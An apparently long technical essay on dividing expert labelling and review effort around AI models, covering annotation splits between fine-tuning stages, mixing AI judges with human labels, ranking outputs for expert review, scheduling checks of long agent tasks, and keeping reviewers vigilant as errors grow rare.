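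Adjusting the allocation as labels come in is also least reliable here. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 answers, experts who label 100 random answers have a 90% chance of finding no example of it. The labels would then show no variation, and only the policy's bonus would keep the task from losing nearly all further labels. Even after 300 labels without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be 1%.

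The survey showed a mild form of this problem. At 2,000 labels, some questions had only 10 to 19, often because their early answers happened to agree. For these questions, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true average only 36% of the time. A formula that also used the variation in the other questions' answers raised this to 73%. A laboratory should therefore set a minimum number of labels for any task where failure would be serious. For very rare failures, it also needs to search where they are more likely and correct for this when estimating the overall rate.

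### When the human labels are wrong

Random disagreement between reviewers does not bias the average. It adds to a task's difficulty, so the Neyman rule assigns the task more labels. Shared mistakes are more harmful. If reviewers all overlook the same subtle flaw in a model's code, prediction-powered inference will pull the AI's estimate towards their mistake. The task will also look easy because the reviewers agree, so the policy will assign its labels to other tasks.

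In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) add experts who check the reviewers. An AI scores every item, ordinary reviewers label a random sample, and experts give the final label for a random part of that sample. A statistical model learns to predict the expert's label from the reviewers' labels and the AI's score. The method uses the expert labels to correct these predictions, then uses the corrected predictions to correct the AI's scores over the full set.

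In one simulated setting, the AI scored 50,000 items, reviewers labelled about 5,000 and experts settled about 1,250. Across the experiments, the method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert verdicts, when the reviewers' labels were informative.

Experts can concentrate on items where reviewers disagree, but they must also check some items where reviewers agree, selected with a known probability. Otherwise nobody would discover a mistake that all the reviewers share. The method treats the expert's verdict as correct, so it cannot detect a flaw that the experts also miss.

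## Dividing annotation between stages of training

A laboratory that buys labels to train a model, rather than to measure it, has to choose between example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and comparisons or other judgements for the later reinforcement-learning (RL) stage. An expert has to write each example, which shows the model what a good answer looks like. Comparing two answers usually takes less work but only indicates which one is better.

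The order of the stages makes the split hard to calculate. The RL stage starts from the model SFT produced, so changing the number of SFT examples also changes the value of each comparison. The Neyman rule does not account for this because it treats tasks as separate. A laboratory also cannot easily buy one label at a time and adjust, as the policy for the 68 survey questions did. Engineers have to train the model again to see how a different split would have worked.

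### More than 1,000 training runs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did this retraining more than 1,000 times, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They gave SFT all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. Most runs used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For the RL stage they mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without first building a separate scoring model.

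With fewer than about 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone did best. With larger budgets, combining SFT with comparisons did better, and the best share of comparisons often grew with the budget. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT.

Skipping SFT worked badly, especially in maths. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Before fine-tuning, the model often answered maths problems with just a number, so the penalty discouraged it from learning to work step by step. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each version of the model and found that training on 10,000 comparisons alone encouraged some reasoning but did not teach the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT first largely solved the problem and improved results on tests such as GSM8K, a set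 of grade-school maths problems, by 15–20%.

The result for small budgets may matter most when specialists are scarce. If writing one example takes 20 minutes, writing 1,000 takes 333 hours. A laboratory that can get only 200 hours from its virologists should probably ask them to write answers, and it hardly needs a formal analysis to decide this. However, the four tasks did not require such specialists, and a model that has already had SFT may gain less from more examples.

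### The near-optimal region

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for all the splits that work nearly as well as the best one. If r is the share of the budget for SFT and P(r) is the trained model's score, the near-optimal region is every r for which

P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × the highest score at any split

where ε is the tolerance. If the best split scores 80 and the tolerance is 10%, every split that scores at least 72 is in the region. Its width is the distance between the lowest and highest shares that qualify.

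Wang and colleagues used the same four tasks and five splits, with models of up to 14 billion parameters from three families and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They tested DPO and a second RL method, GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. Their main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000, where results were noisy.

At a 10% tolerance, the near-optimal region covered 55% to 75% of possible splits for most tasks. It also carried over from small models to large ones more reliably than the single best split. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the smallest model in a family at all five splits, finding its near-optimal region and using the middle of that region for the large model. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split scored within 5% of the best in 94.3% of cases and within 10% in 97.1%.

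The next table compares two ways to split the budget: using a pilot on a small model, and always splitting it equally. It shows how often each method's split fell in the larger model's near-optimal region.

| Task and model family | Tolerance | Small-model pilot | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instructions, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
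| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instructions, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

An equal split is a reasonable guess if a 10% loss is acceptable, but a poor one if the limit is 5%. The pilot's five training runs cost about $2.10 in computing, the same as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model.

### What a better split is worth

In value-of-information terms, the decision is how to split annotation between stages, and the pilot is the study that informs it. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average loss from using the default split instead of the best one. If the default is sure to be within 5% of the best score, no study of the split can improve the score by more than about 5%. Near a smooth peak, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best split. A pilot that halves the error in the split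 therefore removes about three-quarters of the loss, and a more precise study can add little.

However, making up a small loss in score without changing the split can take many more examples. Suppose that four times as many examples cut a model's errors by 13%, raising its score from 80% to 82.6%. If the best split scores 82.6%, a split that scores 80% is only 3% below the peak, well inside the near-optimal region at a 5% tolerance. Yet a laboratory that kept this split would need four times as many examples to close the gap. This may explain how the region can be wide even though Raghavendra and colleagues found that 5,000 well-divided examples could match 20,000 badly divided ones. At 67 cents each, a price they cite for a human comparison, the extra 15,000 would cost about $10,000. A pilot that finds the better split is worth that much if the laboratory would otherwise have paid for the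 extra examples.

The pilot also requires extra annotation, on top of its computing costs. Testing all five splits at the full budget takes enough example answers to spend everything on SFT and enough comparisons to spend everything on the RL stage, so a budget of 10,000 annotations requires 20,000. Wang and colleagues could use public datasets, but a laboratory buying new expert work would have to double its annotation budget to run the pilot.

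It could instead run the pilot on old data from a similar task, or buy the new data in stages. With a budget of 20,000, it could start with 5,000 example answers and 5,000 comparisons. Any final split that gives comparisons between 25% and 75% of the budget would use all of these. It could test the five splits on them at a total of 5,000, then decide how to spend the other half of the budget. However, the best share for comparisons tends to grow with the budget, so a split chosen from the small test may put too much into SFT.

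### Annotation costs and computing costs

Both studies measure the budget in annotation because computing was cheap by comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a rented processor, at $1.75. Their method adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

| Item | Cost per example |
|---|---|
| Human-written answer | $0.50–$1.00 |
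| Human comparison | $0.67 |
| Answer written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 | $0.0023 |
| Comparison made by GPT-4o | $0.0011 |
| Computing | $0.000175 |

Human annotation cost roughly 3,000 to 6,000 times as much as the computing, so a laboratory can ignore the cost of computing when people do the annotation. GPT-4o's comparisons cost only about six times as much as the computing. Much larger models need more computing per example, while specialists charge far more than ordinary annotators, so the ratio could rise or fall.

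The best split also depends on the relative price of examples and comparisons. Raghavendra and colleagues found that at most prices, it was better to spend more on comparisons after some initial SFT. Spending most of the money on SFT was better only when the budget was small or an example cost much less than a comparison. Wang and colleagues tested prices at which an example cost one, two, five or ten times as much as a comparison. The range of near-optimal splits generally widened as examples became more expensive, so the exact split mattered less.

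The region of near-optimal splits shrank when they measured the budget in processor time instead. DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT, so they counted each DPO comparison as two SFT examples. For maths, the smallest Llama model had only one near-optimal split among those tested, even at a 10% tolerance. The region for the 8-billion-parameter model covered 25% of possible splits.

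A laboratory therefore can't assume that the optimum is flat. An expert who compares two long pieces of code may have to check both line by line, which could take longer than writing a short example. A laboratory with such costs might have a much narrower range of good splits than the main results suggest. But in this test the best split was the same for all model sizes, so a pilot with a small model would still have found it.

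### Ten per cent of what

A 10% tolerance allows a large loss in some uses. If the best split gives a model that answers 90% of medical questions correctly, a split whose model answers 81% correctly still counts as near-optimal, even though that model makes almost twice as many errors.

The 10 per cent tolerance is also measured against the whole score rather than the improvement from training. On helpfulness, Wang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored about 2.0 before training and about 2.3 afterwards. Ten per cent of 2.3 is 0.23, so a split could lose about three-quarters of the improvement and still count as near-optimal. They acknowledge that a wide near-optimal region on this task may partly mean that no split helped much. Because a laboratory pays for annotation to improve its model, it should set the tolerance as a share of the improvement.

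The finding that the region widens as models grow calls for similar caution, because a fixed percentage tolerance allows a bigger drop in points when the best score is higher. For example, 10% is four points for a model that scores 40 and eight for one that scores 80. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute the widening to the fixed relative tolerance and do not claim that large models are less sensitive to the split. When they allowed every model the same drop in points, the widening largely remained for Qwen but weakened for Llama. For maths, the largest Llama model had a single near-optimal split. The region still carried over from small to large models in most of these tests.

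All the scores measure ordinary performance, such as correct maths answers or how closely a summary's wording matches a reference, so a rare harm would barely change them. Suppose the model from one split gives dangerous help once in 1,000 answers, and the model from another does so once in 100. The share of safe answers falls from 99.9% to 99%, a loss of less than 1%, so both splits would count as near-optimal even at a 2% tolerance. A laboratory that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests needs a test of attempted misuse, with a limit on the number of failures instead of a percentage of the best score. Neither study shows whether the optimum would be flat on such a test.

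### Comparisons by people and by AI judges

Once a laboratory has decided how much to spend on comparisons, it can have an AI model judge most of the pairs and save its experts for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, test one way to choose:

1. An AI model picks the better answer in every pair.
2. Engineers train a scoring model on these choices and calculate how far the chosen answer outscores the rejected one in each pair.
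3. They keep the AI's choice where the gap is large, and reverse it where the rejected answer scores much higher.
4. People judge pairs where the scoring model gives the AI's choice little support.
5. Engineers train a new scoring model on the human choices, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI choices with large gaps. They then return to step 3.

Xu and colleagues simulated the human judgements with existing labels from two public datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). With human labels for 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, the scoring model's agreement with people on new pairs rose to 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. On TL;DR, labels for 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%.

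They then used the scoring model to label all the pairs and trained a language model on them. The table shows how often its answers beat those of a model trained only with SFT, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Who chose the better answers | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs selected by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
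| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected labels did better than a full set of human labels, perhaps because the method filtered out inconsistent ones. But choosing the right pairs was not enough. When Xu and colleagues neither repeated the human labels nor filtered doubtful AI labels, five rounds of corrections raised agreement on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%. When they did both, agreement reached 87.7%. Much of the advantage over random selection may therefore come from how the method uses the labels. Spreading the human work over several rounds also helped, but very small batches brought no clear benefit, so an expert team might need to meet only two or three times.

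The method is weakest where the AI judge is confidently wrong. If GPT-4o consistently prefers persuasive but false medical advice, the scoring model will learn the same preference and produce a large gap between the two answers' scores, so the pair will never reach a doctor. Xu and colleagues do have people check some high-gap pairs, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. A laboratory should also send experts a large enough random sample of high-gap pairs to reveal consistent errors of this kind.

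*HyPAC* (2026) describes a rule that sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a person, aiming for the lowest cost that keeps total errors below a limit the laboratory chooses. The rule assumes that people are the most accurate of the three, which may not hold for a tired reviewer or a task outside the reviewer's field.

Comparisons can also help measure a quantity, such as the average quality of a set of answers. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider an analyst who has two AI predictions for every item. The analyst can pay someone to say which prediction is closer to the truth, or pay more for the true value. They prove that some true values are always necessary, because an estimate without them can stay wrong however many comparisons the analyst buys. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price.

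### Training or testing before release

No published study appears to divide a laboratory's expert budget between training a model and testing it before release. Studies of annotation often leave testing out of the budget. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for choosing which wildlife data to have experts label, finds that researchers almost never count the labels they use to check a model. It recommends setting separate budgets for training and checking, and reporting the split.

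The closest experiment concerns medical images. A hospital might accept an AI model's answer without review if the model's confidence is above a threshold, but it needs labelled questions to show that the threshold keeps errors below a limit. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared using all the labels to set the threshold with using half of them to train a better measure of confidence. With 1,000 labelled questions about scans and X-rays, an error limit of 20% and results pooled over five models, dividing the labels raised the share of answers that could skip review from 6.8% to 37.6%. With 500 labels and only one of the models, it lowered the share from 48.7% to 5.1%, because too few labels remained to prove that the threshold was safe. No method allowed any answers to skip review at an error limit of 5%.

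Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, divided labels between training a predictor and correcting its errors. The aim was to estimate the average rating of a large set of wine reviews. With n labels, of which s go to training, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(a × s^−α + b) / (n − s)

The numerator is the prediction error, which falls as training labels increase, and the denominator is the number of labels left for the correction. Ye and colleagues fitted a = 11.06, α = 0.318 and b = 2.17 to their data. For 10,000 labels, the formula gives a best training share of 10.3%. The best share they observed was 10%, and results were nearly as good anywhere between 5% and 20%. By the same formula, an equal split would raise the variance by 54% compared with the best share.

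In both experiments, the labels trained an accessory to the AI model or a predictor used for measurement. A laboratory preparing a release has a harder problem, because training changes how much a test is worth. In the earlier release example, full release had an expected value of $70,000 with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the better test added $8,700. If the laboratory could instead use the same expert hours for training that halved the chance of a flaw to 5%, the expected value of full release would rise by $15,000 to $85,000, so training would be the better use of the hours.

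The test would then become worthless, because the laboratory would release the model in full whatever the result. Even a flagged model would have a 29.6% chance of being flawed, just below the 30% at which restriction becomes the better choice. Adding the separate values of training and testing would therefore overstate the value of doing both. But the laboratory can rely on the 5% figure only if it has tested models and found evidence that this kind of training removes flaws.

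## Choosing which AI outputs an expert reviews

Experts who review a model in use may have time to read only 5% to 50% of its outputs. The Neyman rule can help them decide how many contract summaries to read, but not which ones.

Choosing outputs well can save an expert a lot of reviewing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%, probably because the second system's mistakes were easier to identify before review.

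### Three ways to rank the same queue

Uncertainty sampling sends the expert the outputs whose chance of a fault is nearest 50%. Engineers can also rank outputs by how much the expert's verdict should improve the prediction of whether each output is faulty. Value-of-information analysis ranks them by how much the verdict should improve the decision about what to do with the output.

These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a company gains $100 by using a sound output, loses $400 by using a faulty one and gets nothing if it discards the output. It should use an output only if the chance of a fault is below 20%. Its expert has time to review one of three outputs.

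| | Market forecast | Code change | Contract summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 50% | 75% | 15% |
| Faults the expert would catch | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Sound outputs the expert would wrongly flag | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a fault after a clean verdict | 40% | 25% | 4% |
| Chance of a fault after a flag | 60% | 96% | 59% |
| Expected fall in variance | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.049 |
| Expected gain from a better decision | $0 | $0 | $39.50 |

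Only the contract summary is worth reviewing. The company would otherwise use it, and a review has a 12% chance of preventing a $400 loss and an 8.5% chance of making the company forgo a $100 gain. The AI is most uncertain about the market forecast, but the expert knows little more about it than the AI does. Reviewing the code change would give the company the most information, but even if the expert found no fault, there would still be a 25% chance of one, so the company would discard the change either way.

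As a shortcut, the company could review the output closest to its 20% threshold, which is again the contract summary. This method requires no information about the expert, but it wastes time if the expert cannot judge outputs near the threshold.

### Boundary regret

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested these rules on chest X-rays. Their measure, boundary regret, is the loss from sticking with the AI's preferred action after hearing the expert's verdict:

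BR(h) = maxₐ E[NB(a, θ) | h] − E[NB(a₀, θ) | h]

Here h is the verdict and a₀ is the best action based on the AI's estimate alone. If the expert flags the contract summary, using it anyway would lose an expected $193, so the boundary regret is $193. If the expert doesn't flag it, the boundary regret is zero. The chance of a flag is 20.5%, so the average boundary regret is $39.50. This average always equals the EVSI of the review, which Shah and colleagues verified with a computer proof checker.

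A queue has to be in order before the expert has read anything, so the score relies on a forecast of the verdict. For each case, a program does the following:

1. Predict how likely the expert is to give each possible verdict.
2. Estimate what the chance of disease would be after each verdict.
3. Calculate the boundary regret for each verdict and average the results, weighted by the verdicts' probabilities.

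The program learns these relationships from other cases that the same expert has already read and for which the truth is known.

The data came from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had each read 500 images for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, which gave 25 pairs of reader and condition. For each pair, Shah and colleagues treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. They used 30% of the images to adjust the AI's probabilities and the rest for testing.

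They repeated the test with three sets of rewards. When both kinds of error carry the same penalty, it is best to diagnose disease if its probability exceeds one half. This threshold falls to one sixth when the penalty for a missed disease is five times that for a false alarm, and rises to five sixths when the penalties are reversed.

The table shows the gain per 100 cases over using the AI alone. With equal costs, one unit is one more correct diagnosis. The last column counts the pairs in which boundary regret did better than, worse than or the same as distance from the threshold.

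| Costlier error | Share reviewed | Boundary regret | Distance from threshold | AI's uncertainty | Improvement in prediction | Better / worse / same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 4.59 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 2.09 | 20 / 2 / 3 |
| Neither | 10% | 8.83 | 7.43 | 7.43 | 4.55 | 24 / 0 / 1 |
| Neither | 20% | 16.38 | 14.38 | 14.38 | 9.15 | 22 / 1 / 2 |
| Neither | 50% | 33.25 | 27.97 | 27.97 | 25.44 | 25 / 0 / 0 |
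| Missed disease | 5% | 5.14 | 4.90 | 4.29 | 3.30 | 3 / 0 / 22 |
| Missed disease | 10% | 9.99 | 9.65 | 7.68 | 6.10 | 3 / 0 / 22 |
| Missed disease | 20% | 19.14 | 18.89 | 14.86 | 12.86 | 5 / 2 / 18 |
| Missed disease | 50% | 41.13 | 41.61 | 29.55 | 30.69 | 7 / 9 / 9 |
| False alarm | 5% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 / 4 / 20 |
| False alarm | 10% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 / 4 / 21 |
| False alarm | 20% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 / 4 / 20 |
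| False alarm | 50% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 / 2 / 22 |

Boundary regret clearly did best when missed disease and false alarms were weighted equally. Distance from the decision threshold and uncertainty tie in that case because the threshold is 50%, so both select the same outputs. When missed disease was weighted more heavily, the simpler distance rule did almost as well as boundary regret, although boundary regret had a clearer lead at budgets up to 20% in a larger test with six versions of the AI and eight radiologists.

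Boundary regret had no systematic advantage when false alarms were treated as worse than missed disease. The AI seldom put the chance of disease near the five-sixths threshold for diagnosis, and a radiologist's verdict seldom raised it above that threshold. In 18 of the 25 pairs, the estimated value of review was zero for every image. The radiologists still knew things the AI did not, but this knowledge would not have changed the diagnosis.

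The gains with equal costs also depended on the AI being weak. Reviewing a random half of the images added 20 correct diagnoses per 100 cases, so the AI alone must have been wrong on at least 40% of them. Shah and colleagues also looked at highly accurate classifiers of everyday photographs. Even among the cases where a human annotator disagreed most with the AI, about 95% had no boundary regret. A laboratory with a good model should therefore expect much smaller gains from ranking.

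Simpler methods provide much of the benefit. A small decision tree, trained to predict when the radiologist's input would improve the decision, gained 15.23 per 100 cases with equal costs and a 20% budget, compared with 16.38 for boundary regret. A laboratory with no record of its experts' past verdicts could start by choosing cases based on their distance from the threshold, and collect verdicts as it goes.

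The choice of rewards matters more. Shah and colleagues ranked cases as if both errors were equally bad, then scored the decisions with missed disease treated as five times as bad as the other error. At budgets up to 20%, this ranking selected none of the cases that the correct ranking did, and at 50% the total value was 17% lower. Errors in the probabilities matter too. In a simulation, multiplying or dividing the AI's odds by about 2.7 led the program to assign a positive value to about half the cases where review had no value. All these tests used images that the radiologists had already read, so they do not show how a hospital would do if it used this method to choose which images to send to radiologists.

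### What one party knows that the other does not

Before ranking single outputs, a laboratory may want to know whether its experts add anything at all on a certain kind of output. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define a measure for this. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees information V. As with the EVSI, the value of V is the gain over deciding on the prior alone. If D stands for decisions that somebody already makes, the extra value of V is

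R(D and V) − R(D)

If D is the AI's predictions and V is the experts' verdicts, the result is the value of expert review. A result near zero means that even perfect use of the verdicts would hardly help, either because the experts know little that is relevant or because the AI's predictions already reflect what the experts know. Swapping D and V gives the value that the AI's predictions add to the experts' verdicts. Guo and colleagues also define a version for a single piece of information, such as one AI prediction.

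They tested the measure in an experiment with 421 people, who guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and revised their guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants saw six features of each house, but two had meaningless labels such as "Feature X". One AI used all six features, while the other used only the four that people could understand. Added noise kept the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. By the measure, the AI with all six features could add 4.61 percentage points of accuracy to people's own guesses, and the other AI could add 2.00.

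People improved slightly more with the six-feature AI. Their average error fell by 6.24 points, compared with 5.96 for the other AI. The gap widened when Guo and colleagues also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked. With these highlights, the six-feature AI reduced errors by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 with a standard explanation and 5.96 with none. Because Guo and colleagues built the difference in knowledge into the experiment, the results show that the measure can detect such a difference but don't show how often one exists.

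The measure is an upper limit because people do not use information perfectly. In data on spotting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. People who saw the AI's predictions reached only about 30%. An expert's knowledge can also be wasted if the engineer who receives the verdict ignores it.

### Reviewing part of an output

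An expert may not need to assess every aspect of a long document. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, let an AI score every aspect and ask a person about only a few. To choose them, they score each aspect as

β² × Var(H⊥)

H⊥ is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores cannot predict, and β measures how strongly that part affects the final outcome. This score has no square root, unlike the Neyman rule, because the person either judges an aspect or does not.

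A large gap between AI and expert scores does not by itself justify expert review, because a program can correct a consistent error. For example, if the AI always scores clarity two points too high, the program can subtract two points. But if the AI gives nearly every paper the same originality score while experts' scores vary widely, only an expert can supply the missing information.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using ten aspects of each paper to predict its average review score. When asked directly, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. A statistical model using only GPT-5-mini's scores on the ten aspects missed the true review score by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects cut the error to 0.475,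 about the same as the 0.481 with human judgements on all ten.

With a budget of three aspects, the rule always chose the same ones: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed list of these three did just as well, so a laboratory might need to run the calculation only once for each kind of document. Choosing aspects by importance alone did much worse than the rule, and was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 tests. Choosing aspects where the AI and the reviewer seemed likely to disagree also did much worse than the rule.

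An AI had extracted the human judgements from published reviews, including the reviews whose scores it was predicting, so the results are probably too favourable. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, judgements on three aspects still recovered 89% to 95% of the available improvement. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper whichever aspects they judge.

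The rule never chose ethics for human review. At most 3.8% of reviews mentioned it, so the human scores for ethics hardly varied and the formula gave them almost no weight. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always have a person check such aspects, whatever their scores. This takes one extra judgement per paper and hardly changes the accuracy of the predictions. They also recommend a full human review of some randomly chosen papers, to find errors in the aspects that people normally skip.

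### When to check a long piece of work

An AI agent may work through dozens of steps before it delivers a result, and an early mistake can ruin all the later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, ask when a person should step in if they can do so only a few times. In their model, the agent knows only part of what the person wants, so its error grows with every step since the last review. A review reduces the error in the work since the previous one to a fraction κ of what it was. Each review also takes longer than the last, because the person rereads everything so far. With K reviews, the total loss is

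Σ [½κd(d + 1) + η(K − j)d] + ½m(m + 1)

The sum runs over the gaps before each review, numbered from j = 0. Here d is the number of steps in a gap, m is the number of steps after the last review, and η is the cost of reading one step's work relative to how fast errors grow.

Luo and Ding prove that the best gaps never get shorter as the work goes on, except possibly after the last review. With three reviews, the person reads the work from before the first review three times but the work between the second and third only once, so short early gaps reduce the total reading. If reading takes almost no effort, the best gaps before the reviews differ by at most one step. If the effort rises steeply as the work gets longer, it is best to do all the reviews at the start.

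They tested several schedules on two tasks with ten steps each: writing the related-work section of 40 research papers, and building ten web pages. Quality scores run from 1 to 10. The calculated-loss column uses their formula with κ = 0.2 and η = 0.4.

| Reviews after steps | Calculated loss | Paper sections: quality | Paper sections: tokens read | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
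| 1, 2, 3 | 31.0 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 16.0 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 11.0 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 12.0 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 16.6 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

Lengthening the gaps between reviews gave the highest quality on both tasks, but the margins over nearly even spacing (reviews after steps 2, 5 and 8) were within the standard errors. On the paper sections, the schedule hardly affected quality and mainly changed how much the reviewer had to read. In theory, the evenly spaced reviews achieve 98% of the best schedule's improvement over no review. Leaving all the reviews until late required the most reading on both tasks and produced clearly worse web pages, so avoiding that matters more than choosing between lengthening and nearly even gaps.

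In these experiments, language models rather than people did the work, reviewed it and scored the results. The reviewing model had a full description of the intended final product. A human reviewer may notice less, or may only work out what they want after seeing a draft.

The case for early reviews also depends on people rereading everything. Many programmers look only at what has changed since their last review. The total reading then depends only on when the last review takes place, and equal gaps before it become the best choice. The model also leaves out irreversible steps. If an agent is about to delete a database or email a customer, a person should check just before that step, wherever it falls in the schedule.

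### Reviewers who miss things

These methods can overvalue review if they assume the expert is reliable. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a review has worked.

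An AI system's success also makes people check its work less. In earlier interviews by the same team, one person said of an AI system, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research finding that people monitoring for signals detect fewer of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

The boundary-regret score allows for some of this because it learns from experts' actual verdicts, including their mistakes. An expert who often misses a certain fault will get fewer cases with that fault. But the score will be too high if the expert gave those verdicts when fresh and is now working through a long queue in which almost every output is fine.

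### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Checking less when errors are rare can be sensible. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), even an AI reviewer that knew the true error rate checked more as that rate rose. Problems arise when the reviewer does the work of checking but the employer bears the loss from a missed error. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, and an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff alert.

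Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches 80% of faults, while a careless one catches none. The employer pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If a fraction p of the AI's outputs are faulty, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 0.8p. To make careful checking worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $2/(0.8p). That is $25 per correct output when 10% are faulty and $250 when 1% are, and almost all of the money goes to outputs that were already correct before the review.

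*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this growth in proportion to 1/p is unavoidable when pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are indifferent to risk. It also shows that the required pay still grows without limit under any other scheme based only on accuracy.

Their solution is to plant errors. If the employer secretly puts a known error in 5% of outputs and pays $50 for each one the reviewer corrects, careful checking becomes worthwhile again. The expected cost is $2 per output, however accurate the AI is. In simulations, combining planted errors with a better choice of items cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. But the simulated reviewers responded to money exactly as the theory assumed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offers some evidence from real people. Its redesigned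 incentive reduced overreliance on AI advice among 180 participants.

Most laboratory specialists earn a salary, and many care about catching a dangerous flaw whether or not they get a bonus for it, so the theory fits paid annotators better than virologists. But specialists have other work to do, and an hour spent confirming that nothing is wrong may do little for their careers.

### Allocating reviews when detection falls

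When the expert catches fewer flawed outputs, every review loses value, but some lose a larger share than others. The next table uses the earlier payoffs and assumes that the expert wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs. It compares a contract summary that the company would otherwise use with a more doubtful one that it would otherwise discard.

| Faults the expert catches | Value of reviewing a summary with a 15% chance of a fault | Value of reviewing a summary with a 40% chance of a fault |
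|---|---|---|
| 90% | $45.50 | $38.00 |
| 80% | $39.50 | $22.00 |
| 50% | $21.50 | $0 |
| 30% | $9.50 | $0 |

If the expert's detection rate is below about 66%, a clean review isn't enough to justify using the doubtful summary, so reviewing it achieves nothing. The expert can still prevent a loss by flagging the other summary. As the detection rate falls, the company should spend less time trying to clear doubtful outputs and more time checking those it plans to use.

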